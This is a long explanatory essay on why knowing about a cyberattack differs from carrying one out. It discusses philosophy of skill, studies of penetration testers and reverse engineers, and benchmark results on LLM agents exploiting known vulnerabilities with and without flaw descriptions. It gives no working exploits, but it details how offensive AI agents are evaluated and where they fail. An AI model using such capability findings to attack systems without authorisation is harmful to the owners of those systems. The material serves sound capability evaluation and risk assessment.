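# Why knowing about an attack is not enough to carry it out: security knowledge and offensive execution

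## What it means to know an attack and to carry one out

Knowing about a computer attack means being able to state correctly which flaw it relies on, why the flaw exists, and what an attacker could gain. Carrying out the attack means obtaining that gain from a particular machine, however its owner has configured it. A person or an AI model can do the first and fail at the second. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which someone can state, from procedural knowledge, which is the ability to do something and is shown by doing it.

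The difference between knowing an attack and carrying it out matters to anyone who has to judge how dangerous a person or an AI model is. A written exam measures that danger fairly well only if those who can describe an attack can usually carry it out. Otherwise, high marks are weak evidence, and the examiner has to watch an attempt. The size of the gap has to be measured, and it may differ between people and AI models, or between last year's models and this year's.

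### Basic terms

Suppose a company runs a document-sharing service called Tidemark on a machine in its office. The service sends its version number, 4.2, to any program that connects, and a public advisory lists that version as vulnerable. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use; the one in Tidemark lets a visitor open other people's documents. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect. Anyone who reads the advisory knows that the flaw exists, but somebody still has to find or build an exploit.

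A company hires a tester to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Her goal is to reach a payroll file on a second machine. To do this, she has to open shared documents, find a password in them, and use it on the second machine. These steps form an attack chain, a series in which each step depends on what earlier steps obtained.

Researchers mostly measure such skills on substitutes for a live company. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the player recovers a hidden string from a system that its designers made vulnerable on purpose. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs can safely try a multi-step attack. Both are usually built to have a solution, which gives the player an assurance that the tester at the fictional company lacks.

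An AI model that only answers questions cannot attack anything by itself. An agent is a model that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, and a trace is the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and results in one attempt. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the loop as *o*ₜ → *r*ₜ → *a*ₜ → *o*ₜ₊₁, where the agent makes an observation, reasons about it and takes an action, which produces a new observation. With Tidemark, the first observation is the greeting, the reasoning matches its version number to the advisory, the action is a first attempt, and the next observation is whatever comes back. If the agent misreads something in one turn, the mistake becomes part of what it reasons from in the next.

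The survey also uses the term "procedural gap" for what goes wrong when an agent has good tools and little else. An agent with access to a tool may still not know when to use it, how to combine it with others, what to do when it fails or how to check its output. The term applies to agents of every kind, including ones that book flights. When a person carries out the attack and an AI model only helps, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

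### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers usually call this the distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how", after Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle imagined a good chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to follow it.

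Ryle argued that the weak player would not be helped simply by being given a further rule for when each maxim applies. The player would still have to recognise when and how to use that rule, which on the same reasoning would take another rule, and so on without end. He borrowed an illustration from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as well, and still does not see it. Ryle called such a reasoner "inefficient" rather than "ignorant", because he lacks the ability to make the inference, and more premises will not supply it.

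Ryle held that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that knowing the explanation is not what makes the person skilled. Logicians explained how good reasoning works, for example, but people reasoned well before they did. On this view, the tester might know the Tidemark advisory and a long list of sensible precautions by heart, and still fail to notice that the odd reply on her screen calls for one of those precautions.

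### Knowledge that stays unspoken

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with things that people know but cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory about it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to something else. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball will misplay the stroke.

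Polanyi counted recognition as the same kind of skill as riding a bicycle, and it is more directly relevant to computer work. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but on his account the lists are useless until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside, and doctors keep improving at diagnosis for as long as they practise it.

Polanyi argued that people can teach cycling and diagnosis even though they can't put all of the knowledge into words. In his account, every instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by an intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi allowed that careful study can put some of the particulars into words, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining them.

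Why such knowledge stays unspoken is a further question, and the sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, gives three different answers to it:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Anyone who takes the trouble can put it into words, at least a bit at a time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what human bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell this out too.
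- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Collins's example is a master baker: machines can take over much of the work, but judging how imperfect a finished loaf may be and still count as acceptable depends on what the group accepts. He sees no route from present knowledge to a full written account of this kind, though he does not rule out that a genius will find one.

A learner cannot easily tell which kind of tacit knowledge is missing because, as Collins points out, the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. He adds that as long as the knowledge remains unspoken, the learner has to get it through contact with someone who has it. In his early research he studied scientists learning to build a new type of laser, and he later concluded that much of their tacit knowledge had been relational.

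"Tacit" can mean know-how that nobody has written down, or know-how that nobody can fully write down. A single blog post can make the first kind explicit. The distinction matters for arguments that rely on the word, such as the argument by some arms control scholars that written instructions are not enough to make a biological weapon. Ryle's chess player has a different problem, because he cannot use what he has been told even though his opponent has told him everything there is to tell.

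### From stated facts to skill

None of this explains how a person turns knowledge they can state into a skill. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism and built it into a computer model of the mind called ACT. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), he estimated that learning any significant cognitive skill to a reasonable standard takes at least 100 hours, and remarked that a programming student makes only modest progress in that time.

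ACT has two separate stores, one for facts and one for productions, which are rules of the form "if the goal and the situation are such-and-such, do this". Anderson's worked example is adding 614, 438 and 683 on paper, which takes twelve productions. One sets the goal of going through the columns, another starts on the rightmost column, others go down its rows and keep a running total, and another writes the last digit and carries the rest. The fact that 4 and 8 make 12 is in the store of facts and has no effect until a production uses it.

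A beginner at a new skill has only facts about it. The beginner has to use general-purpose rules to interpret those facts one by one, recalling each instruction, holding it in mind and working out what it requires in the current situation. The resulting behaviour is crude, and beginners often mutter the instructions to themselves as they work. Practice then leads to what Anderson calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Composition merges a sequence of rules into one. Proceduralization builds the relevant fact into the rule, so the learner no longer has to retrieve it. Further practice then adjusts where each rule applies and strengthens the rule.

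Strength matters because the rules compete. In the model, the average time to select a rule is *a*/*s*, where *a* is a constant and *s* is the rule's strength, which reflects how often it has succeeded. A specific exception (the plural of "man" is "men") overrides a general rule (add an "s") only if the mind selects the exception before it has finished selecting and applying the general rule. So a habit can override an exception that someone has seldom practised. If security work is similar, a tester could know that version numbers are sometimes misleading and still act on one.

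Anderson gives facts a larger role than Ryle does. In Anderson's theory, someone with only correct facts and general problem-solving ability can already act on those facts, though slowly and with mistakes. That suggests looking for a gradual transition between knowing and doing, whereas Ryle's chess player might suggest a sharp divide.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle was right to separate knowing how from knowing that. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is just knowing a fact about some way of doing it, namely that you could do it that way yourself. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) traces the current debate to an intellectualist account that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published in 2001.

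Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. The natural objection is that a person can know the fact and still be unable to act on it. A swimming instructor might point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her and so knows the fact, but might still drown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, many intellectualists respond that the pupil has to know the fact in a practical way, and critics complain that this "practical way" is either obscure or is know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can already execute. On her account, someone who represents a task practically has broken it down in the same way.

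Evidence from memory research has not settled whether skill depends on knowing facts. H.M., a patient who could form no new memories of facts after brain surgery, improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He seems to have gained a skill without retaining any new facts. But somebody had to explain the task to him again before each trial, and intellectualists take that as a sign that his performance depended partly on knowing facts.

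These views are about people, and applying them to a system trained on text takes some guesswork. The simplest form of intellectualism implies that a model that has learned every true sentence about an attack knows how to carry it out, so exam scores and performance should rise together. In Pavese's version, the outcome depends on what the system can already execute, just as a swimming manual that assumes the reader can float won't teach someone who can't. An agent attacking a computer is better placed than the swimmer because its smallest operations are typed commands, which written instructions can spell out in full. Pavese's version therefore predicts that the agent will succeed where the instructions are complete and have trouble where their writers left things implicit.

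A follower of Ryle would expect that a machine could score full marks on a test of knowledge and still perform poorly, however much text it was trained on, and would want to see it perform. This view is about evidence, and it leaves open the possibility that a machine could acquire the skill, particularly if its developers also train it by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Text contains records of people doing things as well as maxims about how to do them. Collins would not credit a machine with knowledge at all, but he grants that machines can do things, and a judgement of danger depends on what they can do.

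*Think with Skills* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's distinction directly to agents. It uses SkillsBench, a set of varied tasks that come with instructions by human experts. The paper cites an average gain of 16.2 percentage points from such instructions across models and tasks. Yet Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model used in the experiment, completed only 35.0% of the tasks before further training. The team then trained it to first turn the instructions into a plan for the case at hand, with explicit inputs, branches and checks, which raised its success rate to 62.0%.

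The starting figure fits Ryle's view, since the agent failed about two times in three even with expert guidance available. The size of the improvement counts against the view that the gap is permanent. Its cause is less clear, because the training also had the model imitate complete successful runs by a stronger model and then practise with rewards, so planning may account for only part of the improvement.

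### Five places where correct knowledge can fail

Suppose the tester at the fictional company has read and fully understood the advisory. The first line on her screen is a greeting that gives version 4.2, but the company's supplier fixed the flaw last spring without changing the version number. She wrongly concludes that this machine is vulnerable, even though what she knows about version 4.2 is correct. To avoid this mistake, she needs to be able to read tool output and work out what a result does and does not establish about the target.

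Suppose instead that the flaw is there. The advisory describes Tidemark's default setup, but this company has moved its documents to an unusual place and switched off a feature that the published method uses. She has to adapt, which means changing a known method to fit a target that differs from the description.

She does so, tries again, and receives a message that the service could not complete the request. The flaw may be absent, she may have made a mistake, a filter may have blocked the attempt, or the service may have been busy. The message is the same in each case. Debugging is the skill of finding out why an attempt failed, so that she can change something relevant in the next one.

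Some mistakes produce no error message. On the first morning she might have copied the address of a neighbouring machine, which runs an old copy of Tidemark for staff training. Everything she has learned since would be consistent but about the wrong machine. Recovering from errors means noticing an earlier mistake, going back to it, and discarding whatever depended on it.

The last failure can happen without a mistake of this sort. One of the first documents she opened contained a password. Two days and several hundred results later, she reaches the second machine, which asks for a password. She has forgotten the one she found, so she starts to look for another way in. An agent can also lose track of an early result as later output accumulates. Keeping a plan over many steps requires remembering the goal, what earlier steps obtained, and what remains to be done.

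An intellectualist could fairly describe most of this as missing facts. The tester did not know that the supplier had repaired the flaw, or that the address belonged to another machine. The password is the exception, since she had already found it and written it down. The missing facts are about one company's machines in one particular week. No advisory or model's training text would contain them, so she can get them only by trying things and interpreting what happens.

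## How hackers, penetration testers and reverse engineers work

Researchers who have studied real practitioners describe work much like that of the Tidemark tester, but their evidence varies in strength. Interviews depend on people noticing and remembering what they do, and skilled people do a lot without noticing. Some researchers have read the reports that professionals write after a job, or watched them redo an old job. A few have recorded people's clicks, commands or keystrokes as they worked, which shows what they did but usually not why.

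Much of this research is about reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program or chip works without its original design. Even so, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, could find only four earlier studies of how people do it. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, concluded from their interviews that reverse engineering is not typical of offensive security professionals' work, so findings about reverse engineers may not all apply to someone attacking a company's network.

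### How testers choose what to attack

Happe and Cito interviewed twelve professionals who attack systems with the owners' permission. All were men, most likely from Central Europe, and they had nine years' experience on average. The interviews lasted about 55 minutes each.

For the interviewees, knowing an attack includes knowing when it isn't worth trying, which depends first on the contract. A penetration test typically takes five to ten days, so a tester can't use a method that needs weeks of preparation, however well they know it. The interviewees also distinguished between looking for known flaws and bad settings in standard products and looking for new flaws in custom software. One said that nobody looks for new flaws when the job is to test a company's Windows network. Another would attack a Windows server with missing updates before trying an unfamiliar protocol.

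The testers Happe and Cito interviewed often said that intuition guided them during a job. One described an organ that tingles when something looks fishy. When Happe and Cito asked follow-up questions, they found that much of this intuition was expectation. Testers use earlier jobs and their own use of an application to work out how it should behave, then look for places where it behaves differently. Former programmers look for the mistakes they used to make. Testers also pay attention to features they think developers rarely get right, such as file uploads.

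This is close to Polanyi's account of medical diagnosis, in which recognition comes from practice. But the interviewees could put some of it into words when asked, so at least that part was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. They agreed that practice improves the rest, but disagreed about whether people can learn it. One said the best testers he knew had behaved like hackers in kindergarten.

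None of this shows that testers' intuition is good. Happe and Cito point out that testers may find flaws where they look and miss many in the places they habitually ignore. Such a tester would remember many successes without having any record of the flaws they missed.

For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Daniel Votipka and co-authors interviewed 25 white-hat hackers and software testers about how they find vulnerabilities. In a later paper, *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues report the study's finding that experts rely heavily on prior experience. They connect this with a theory that the psychologist Gary Klein and others developed by studying firefighters and military officers. According to this theory, experts recognise parts of a situation from earlier cases and judge it quickly, without comparing many options.

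Testers rely less on written methods than an outsider might expect. All of Happe and Cito's interviewees combined free exploration with checklists or standards when testing web applications. Many checklists were based on guides from OWASP, which publishes free advice on software security. Companies extended these checklists but seldom published their versions. No interviewee mentioned MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, or the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. Happe and Cito also cite a study by van den Hout, who found that only one of the testing methodologies he reviewed was widely used, and that testers did not follow its advice on structuring their work.

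Still, testers kept the lists because they worried about overlooking something serious. One said that his motivation fades after three or four days on the same web application. Using a checklist to help a skilled person who is bored is different from using one to tell an unskilled person what to do.

### Guesses, tests and failed attempts

The testers Happe and Cito interviewed face ambiguous errors much like the one in the Tidemark example. They alter a valid request, send it, and get an error. The cause could be a vulnerability, a filter that worked, or a bug of no use to an attacker, and what they try next depends on which they think it is. Success can be just as unclear. A tester who expects a refusal may instead receive data and be unable to tell whether it belongs to the account he is using.

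The interviewees also distrusted their tools. When a tool identified the software on a target, they asked whether the answer was plausible, and ignored it if not. Some confirmed the database type with the client before restricting a tool to it, a check that a criminal could not make. These are direct, though self-reported, examples of reading tool output critically. The interviews also show that testers often can't tell why an attempt failed, but they contain much less about how testers debug these failures.

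Votipka and colleagues studied the work more directly by asking 16 reverse engineers, each with at least three years' experience, to repeat a recent job while sharing a screen and answering questions. One could not share a screen for technical reasons. Repeating the steps revealed habits that participants might have left out of a description. However, the sessions averaged 70 minutes, while the original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. The participants also already knew how the job had ended and could have forgotten some of the dead ends.

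The researchers divided what they saw into three phases:

- **Overview.** None of the 16 knew beforehand how the program was organised. Fifteen began by listing the readable text inside it and the outside functions it calls, and seven ran it to see what it did.
- **Scanning.** They then skimmed the promising parts for familiar patterns, which researchers call beacons. One malware analyst noticed the addresses of three famous websites, then code for opening a connection, then a check on the result. He concluded that the malware was testing whether it had internet access.
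- **Focused experiment.** Once they had a definite guess, most of them tested it by running the program under chosen conditions. Another analyst suspected that some malware used a known encryption method called Blowfish. He downloaded a public version, compared the code, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched.

After each experiment, they went back to scanning with better questions, and they repeated the cycle until they had what they wanted. The cycle resembles an agent's loop, but with a more explicit guess. Of the 16, 15 based their guesses mostly on similarity to something they had seen before. When they had no relevant memory, they used crude rules, such as starting with the largest function in the program. Anyone could write down such a rule for a beginner, but fifteen years of remembered malware would be harder to write down.

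Participants also knew from experience when a tool was wrong. Many used a decompiler, which turns a program's machine instructions back into something like the code a programmer would write, but makes mistakes. One participant suspected an error when the decompiler showed a loop that could never end, since programmers rarely write anything that strange. Five participants described weighing a tool's convenience against its inaccuracy in this way. This study gives better evidence of skill in reading output than the interviews do, because the researchers could watch people interpret real results.

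Votipka and colleagues found less evidence about the other skills. Fourteen participants took notes and renamed parts of the code as they understood them, and one said he could usually hold only two operations in his head, which is some evidence of how people keep track of a long task. The study has little on recovering from mistakes beyond one man's remark that he had been "burned in the past" by long dead ends and now checks a program's defences early. The researchers also deliberately excluded beginners, so the study cannot show that the experts' habits made them successful.

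Failed attempts are much more prominent in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017). Three security companies added protections to their products to make the code hard to understand or alter, then had professional teams attack them. The teams had to defeat a media player's copy protection, forge a key for a licence manager, and log in to a one-time password system without valid credentials. The teams refused to be recorded, so Ceccato and colleagues worked from the teams' written reports, in which seven researchers made 459 annotations.

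In these reports, teams often learned something from a failure. When one team could not attach a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting it, they worked out that something was already attached to the program and guessed that it was there to keep debuggers out. In another case, a copy of the program's memory seemed to have parts missing, so the team doubted the tool and changed its approach. To check a guess about a protection, a team might first build a small program with a similar protection and study that.

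The teams also adapted constantly, modifying tools that did not work on the target and writing new ones when modification was not enough. They usually preferred bypassing a protection to removing it, because removal took more effort. Estimating effort was part of the skill, and they dropped approaches that would probably have worked but would have taken too much of it. Some obstacles were mundane, such as the device's limits on file size and network access, and would not appear in an account of how the protection works.

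This is the most direct evidence from practitioners for debugging and for adapting a method to the target. But it comes from only three reports, and 279 of the 459 annotations concern the media player. The reports contain no time measurements. The researchers had asked the teams to write about obstacles, decisions and assumptions, which must partly explain how much the reports discuss them.

### Experts and beginners on the same task

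Mantovani and colleagues compared 39 novices with 33 experts by recording them as they analysed the same two unfamiliar programs, for 272 hours in all. Their online platform looked like a normal reverse-engineering tool but blurred everything except one basic block, a short run of instructions that the computer executes from start to finish. Participants had to move the mouse to a block to read it, so the researchers knew what each person was looking at and for how long.

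Experts visited fewer blocks than novices and, on average, spent under two seconds on 22% of the blocks they visited. Novices kept returning to the same parts of the code, while experts got more from a first visit. Mantovani and colleagues had started from a comparison with chess, where a master considers a few good moves rather than every possible one, and the recordings fit that comparison. The recordings also support what Votipka's participants said about scanning for familiar patterns, without relying on people's descriptions of their own thinking.

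The platform's blurring can slow people down and stops them from glancing across the screen. Participants could not run the programs, so the recordings include no experiments. They provide evidence of how people interpret what is on the screen, but hardly any of how they adapt or debug an attack. The recordings also do not show whether an expert correctly recognised a block as irrelevant or made a quick guess, although the experts' results suggest that such guesses are often right.

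Novices may not be able to simply copy how experts explore a program, because studies seem to disagree about what experts do. Mantovani and colleagues found that beginners tended to explore "horizontally" and more skilled people "vertically". But the survey *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Vessey on reading and debugging ordinary source code, in which both groups surveyed the code broadly and only the novices also went deep into one part at a time. If "horizontally" and "vertically" mean roughly the same as broadly and deeply, the two findings conflict. The better route may depend on the task, in which case part of an expert's skill is choosing it.

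The survey also reports a job analysis by Cowley, who identified five milestones in becoming an expert at understanding binary code. One of the last is a track record of solving binary code problems without help, so on this account the profession judges expertise by performance.

Even a little experience seems to help. *REVERSIM* (2023) compares novices with 47 somewhat more experienced people on the same hardware tasks. Most of this second group were computer science students or people attending a workshop, and on average they rated their prior knowledge between "low" and "medium". They tended to do better than novices at solving tasks on the first attempt, though the relative difficulty of most tasks was similar for both groups.

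Researchers can make recordings on a larger scale when a computer can check the answer. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) collected snapshots of over 300 successful attempts at "perfect decompilation", which means writing source code that produces exactly the original program. Nobody has to judge whether the person understood the program, because the result either matches the original or does not. Since the snapshots come only from successful attempts, they cannot show where other people give up.

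### Students with the same training

The most useful human study of whether knowledge turns into execution may be a small one about computer chips. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) gave security students a 14-week course and then a harder task. The students had to remove a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner, from a circuit design. Of the design's 4,653 components, 30 carried the watermark. The researchers analysed the log files of eight students, all of whom had scored above 95% on the training tasks.

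All eight students succeeded, taking 254 minutes on average. Their times varied widely, and the researchers looked closely at the slowest and the fastest.

| | Slowest student | Fastest student |
|---|---|---|
| Finding components that might carry the watermark | 54 min | 20 min |
| Checking which ones did | 228 min | 111 min |
| Removing the watermark | 116 min | 37 min |
| Total | 398 min | 169 min |
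| Scripts run | 132 | 62 |
| Scripts free of syntax errors | 73% | 47% |

(The paper's text gives the two middle times the wrong way round, as its totals make clear. The fastest student's times add up to 168 because of rounding.)

Both students got stuck on how to read data out of the suspect components, the faster one for 10 minutes and the slower one for about 70. The course had taught them every method they needed, and a coding guide with examples was available throughout. The slower student wrote cleaner scripts, so poor programming does not explain the difference either. The faster student split the problem into parts, solved one, and reused the solution for the others. He also read the watermark out in a way that would help him remove it later.

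The slower student looks like a beginner in Anderson's theory, who has the facts but applies them slowly. He also partly resembles Ryle's chess player, but he did eventually solve the problem, and what he lacked only delayed him by about an hour.

Becker and colleagues suggest that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, might account for part of the difference. The fastest student scored 126 on a working memory test and the slowest scored 108. They had too few participants to test the idea statistically, and one student with a low score did not fit the pattern. The logs show that people stalled and what they were working on at the time, but the researchers inferred from reading the scripts that the cause was poor planning or slow recall of the training.

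The researchers also gave the task to an expert with five years' experience, who took 162 minutes, about as long as the fastest student. The students were the best performers in their group, and this was one task of moderate size, but the result counts against any claim that this kind of skill always takes years to acquire. Fourteen weeks of teaching and supervised practice had brought at least one student up to a practitioner's speed. Eight of those weeks included practical work, so the result is weak evidence of what reading alone would have achieved.

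### Operations that last for days

Keeping a plan over many steps rarely comes up when the task involves a single program. Happe and Cito's interviewees described it mainly when discussing red teams, which covertly attack a whole company to reach a set goal. Such a job takes 30 days or more and usually three or four people. The team maps the machines it has found or broken into and compares this map with an imagined one of the company that includes the goal. When the two maps overlap, the team should be able to reach the goal. Adding people partway through is awkward because newcomers don't know what the others have learned about the target.

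Those are descriptions from memory. The closest thing to a recording of such an operation comes from GAMBiT, a project in a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking their own copy of a simulated company network with about 40 machines. They all started from the same machine with the same tools, and had goals such as finding targets and taking data out. The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands and network traffic, and collected the attackers' notes.

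For the first and third experiments, the researchers also set traps, which were files, accounts and commands designed to trigger known errors of judgement. Some encouraged attackers to persist with an approach that was not working, an error known as the sunk-cost fallacy. Others were misleadingly named, such as an account that looked like an administrator's but was not. For comparison, the second experiment had no traps.

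*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 attackers from the second and third experiments. A language model sorted intrusion detection alerts into 11 categories of technique, which produced 1,964 uses. Of these, 1,399 (71%) were reconnaissance, meaning gathering information about the target. In the logs, 19 people gained initial access to a machine, 13 moved from one machine to another, and only three took data out.

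The 71% is a share of alerts, not of time or effort, so those numbers don't measure how far each attacker got. A scan of a network sets off many alerts, while logging in with a stolen password may set off none. Only one person's logs showed "persistence", which means securing a way back into a machine. Yet an earlier GAMBiT analysis of the attackers' own notes had found enough mentions of persistence to relate them statistically to people's appetite for risk. The two analyses may have covered different participants, but it seems likely that quiet steps went undetected, and the logs may be less complete than the notes.

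Kim and colleagues also found that scores on psychological tests predicted which techniques people used, but whether they had entered as experts or in an open division did not. For example, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines more often relative to how much reconnaissance they did. The researchers suggest that among skilled attackers, habits of thought may shape tactics more than experience does.

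That conclusion needs care because the study measured the mix of techniques people used, and an expert could use the same mix as everyone else but succeed far more often. The counts also varied over three times as much as the statistical model assumes. In a model of this type, that normally makes chance patterns look significant too often, although Kim and colleagues say it makes their tests stricter. The paper also reports leaving out 31 people, five more than the participant numbers in the dataset allow.

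The mix of techniques also did not differ significantly between the experiments with and without traps. The comparison did not measure how long participants persisted with a dead end, which is what matters for recovering from errors, but the recordings could be used to measure it. Participants also filled in questionnaires, hourly and at the end of each day, about the techniques they had intended to use and the ones they had applied. Comparing those answers with the keystrokes would show how often skilled attackers set out to do something they know how to do and end up doing something else.

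## Testing whether knowledge is what is missing

Researchers can test whether missing knowledge causes an AI agent's failures by running the agent twice against the same target, once with a piece of information and once without. If missing knowledge caused the failures, supplying it should remove them. This comparison is possible because an agent normally starts each attempt with no memory of the last one. Human testers can't forget a security advisory before attacking the same machine again, and recordings of people at work rarely show whether someone failed because they lacked a fact.

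### The arithmetic

In this test, an agent attempts the same set of targets in two rounds and receives a description of each flaw in only one round. The model, scaffold, tools, number of tries and time limit stay the same. If the agent succeeds on a fraction *p*₀ of the targets without the descriptions and *p*₁ with them, the share of failures removed by the descriptions is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

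Suppose an agent attacks 100 systems like Tidemark. It breaks into 20 without the advisories and 50 with them. The advisories prevent 30 of the 80 failures, or 37.5%. The other 50 must have other causes.

The gain of 30 systems is a net figure. The agent might have gained 35 systems and lost five that it could break into before, perhaps because it followed the advisory instead of trying an easier route. Checking for this requires comparing the results target by target. The 50 remaining failures aren't necessarily failures of execution either, since the agent may have lacked time, a tool, or the background knowledge needed to use the advisory.

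### Two early results that disagree

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 with and without descriptions of 15 published flaws in websites, Python packages and other software. A one-day vulnerability is one that is public but not yet repaired on a particular system. Most of the descriptions came from the CVE database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five tries when it had the description, and one (7%) when it did not. The description removed 12 of the 14 failures, so knowledge seems to have been nearly all that GPT-4 lacked.

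Two other results in the paper complicate this. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them. With the descriptions, it failed on only two targets, so they must have helped it exploit at least two of the four flaws it had identified but not exploited. Knowing what kind of flaw to look for was evidently not enough, and the descriptions supplied something more, such as the flaw's exact location.

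Even with the description, the agent succeeded in only 40% of individual tries. Most of these failures came from unreliability rather than ignorance of the flaw, since the agent usually succeeded on the same target in another try with the same description. It could also search the web, so a description may sometimes have led it to published instructions.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) got almost the opposite result in *Cybench*, which uses 40 CTF challenges from professional competitions. They broke each challenge into subtasks, questions that lead towards the solution, such as which file contains the login details and which contains the flaw. They compared how often agents recovered the hidden string with and without these questions. With the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven challenges to six, GPT-4o from five to seven, and Llama 3.1 405B from three to six.

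The models were much better at answering the subtask questions than at finishing the challenges. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 46.8% on the subtasks but recovered the final string in only 10% of the challenges. The hardest challenge took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Its questions pointed to the right technique, but no model carried it out.

However, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 15 steps in total without the questions and five steps per question with them, so the questions were not the only difference. A question is also a weaker hint than an answer, and differences of one to three challenges in single attempts could easily be due to chance. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three attempts and a more flexible terminal, the questions raised its success rate from 20.0% to 27.5%.

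### Varying how much the agent is told

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o against 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the published descriptions. The paper reports conflicting figures. Its results section gives success rates of up to 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its abstract gives 13% as the best result overall, and its introduction gives that figure for agents that had the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 8.0% and 10.0% without the description and 7.0% and 12.5% with it, apparently for one attempt and for five. The 12.5% would round to the abstract's 13%. By either set of figures, the agents failed to exploit at least three-quarters of the flaws even with the description.

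One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and saw that it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described. A later audit found problems in how the original benchmark judged success, so all of these figures are rough. *CyberEvolver* also lists newer results, but they come from different agents under different rules, so the differences between them would not isolate the effect of the description.

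Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, used a far larger set of 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. This proves that the flaw is there, which is less than a full attack. The benchmark has four levels of information:

- Level 0 provides only the program's source code.
- Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, with its approximate location and cause.
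- Level 2 adds the error report from a crash that a known solution produced.
- Level 3 adds the repair.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0 and 9.4% at Level 1, and the extra material at Levels 2 and 3 raised its success much further. The description added at Level 1 nearly tripled the number of successes but removed only about 6% of the failures. Part of the remaining difficulty seems to be building the input. The known solution was longer than 100 bytes in two-thirds of the tasks, and both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of those. Wang and colleagues take a long solution as a sign that the program processes its input in complicated ways, and a 24-word description does little to help a model handle that processing.

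Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. In their web tasks, the agent starts with only the address of an application. At the next level it also learns which pages contain flaws, and at the highest level it learns the type of each flaw. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, raised its score from 16.1% without hints to 33.0% with the fullest hints. In a second set of tasks, inside simulated company networks, the fullest hints include named vulnerabilities and the locations of leaked passwords. They raised the same agent's score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

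| Experiment | Model | Success without the information | Success with it | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, best of five tries | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one try | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one try | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | none |
| Zhu and colleagues, best of five tries | GPT-4o | 10% or 13% | 12.5% or 25% | 3% or 14% |
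| Wang and colleagues, Level 0 against Level 1 | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 6% |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, company networks | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 21% |

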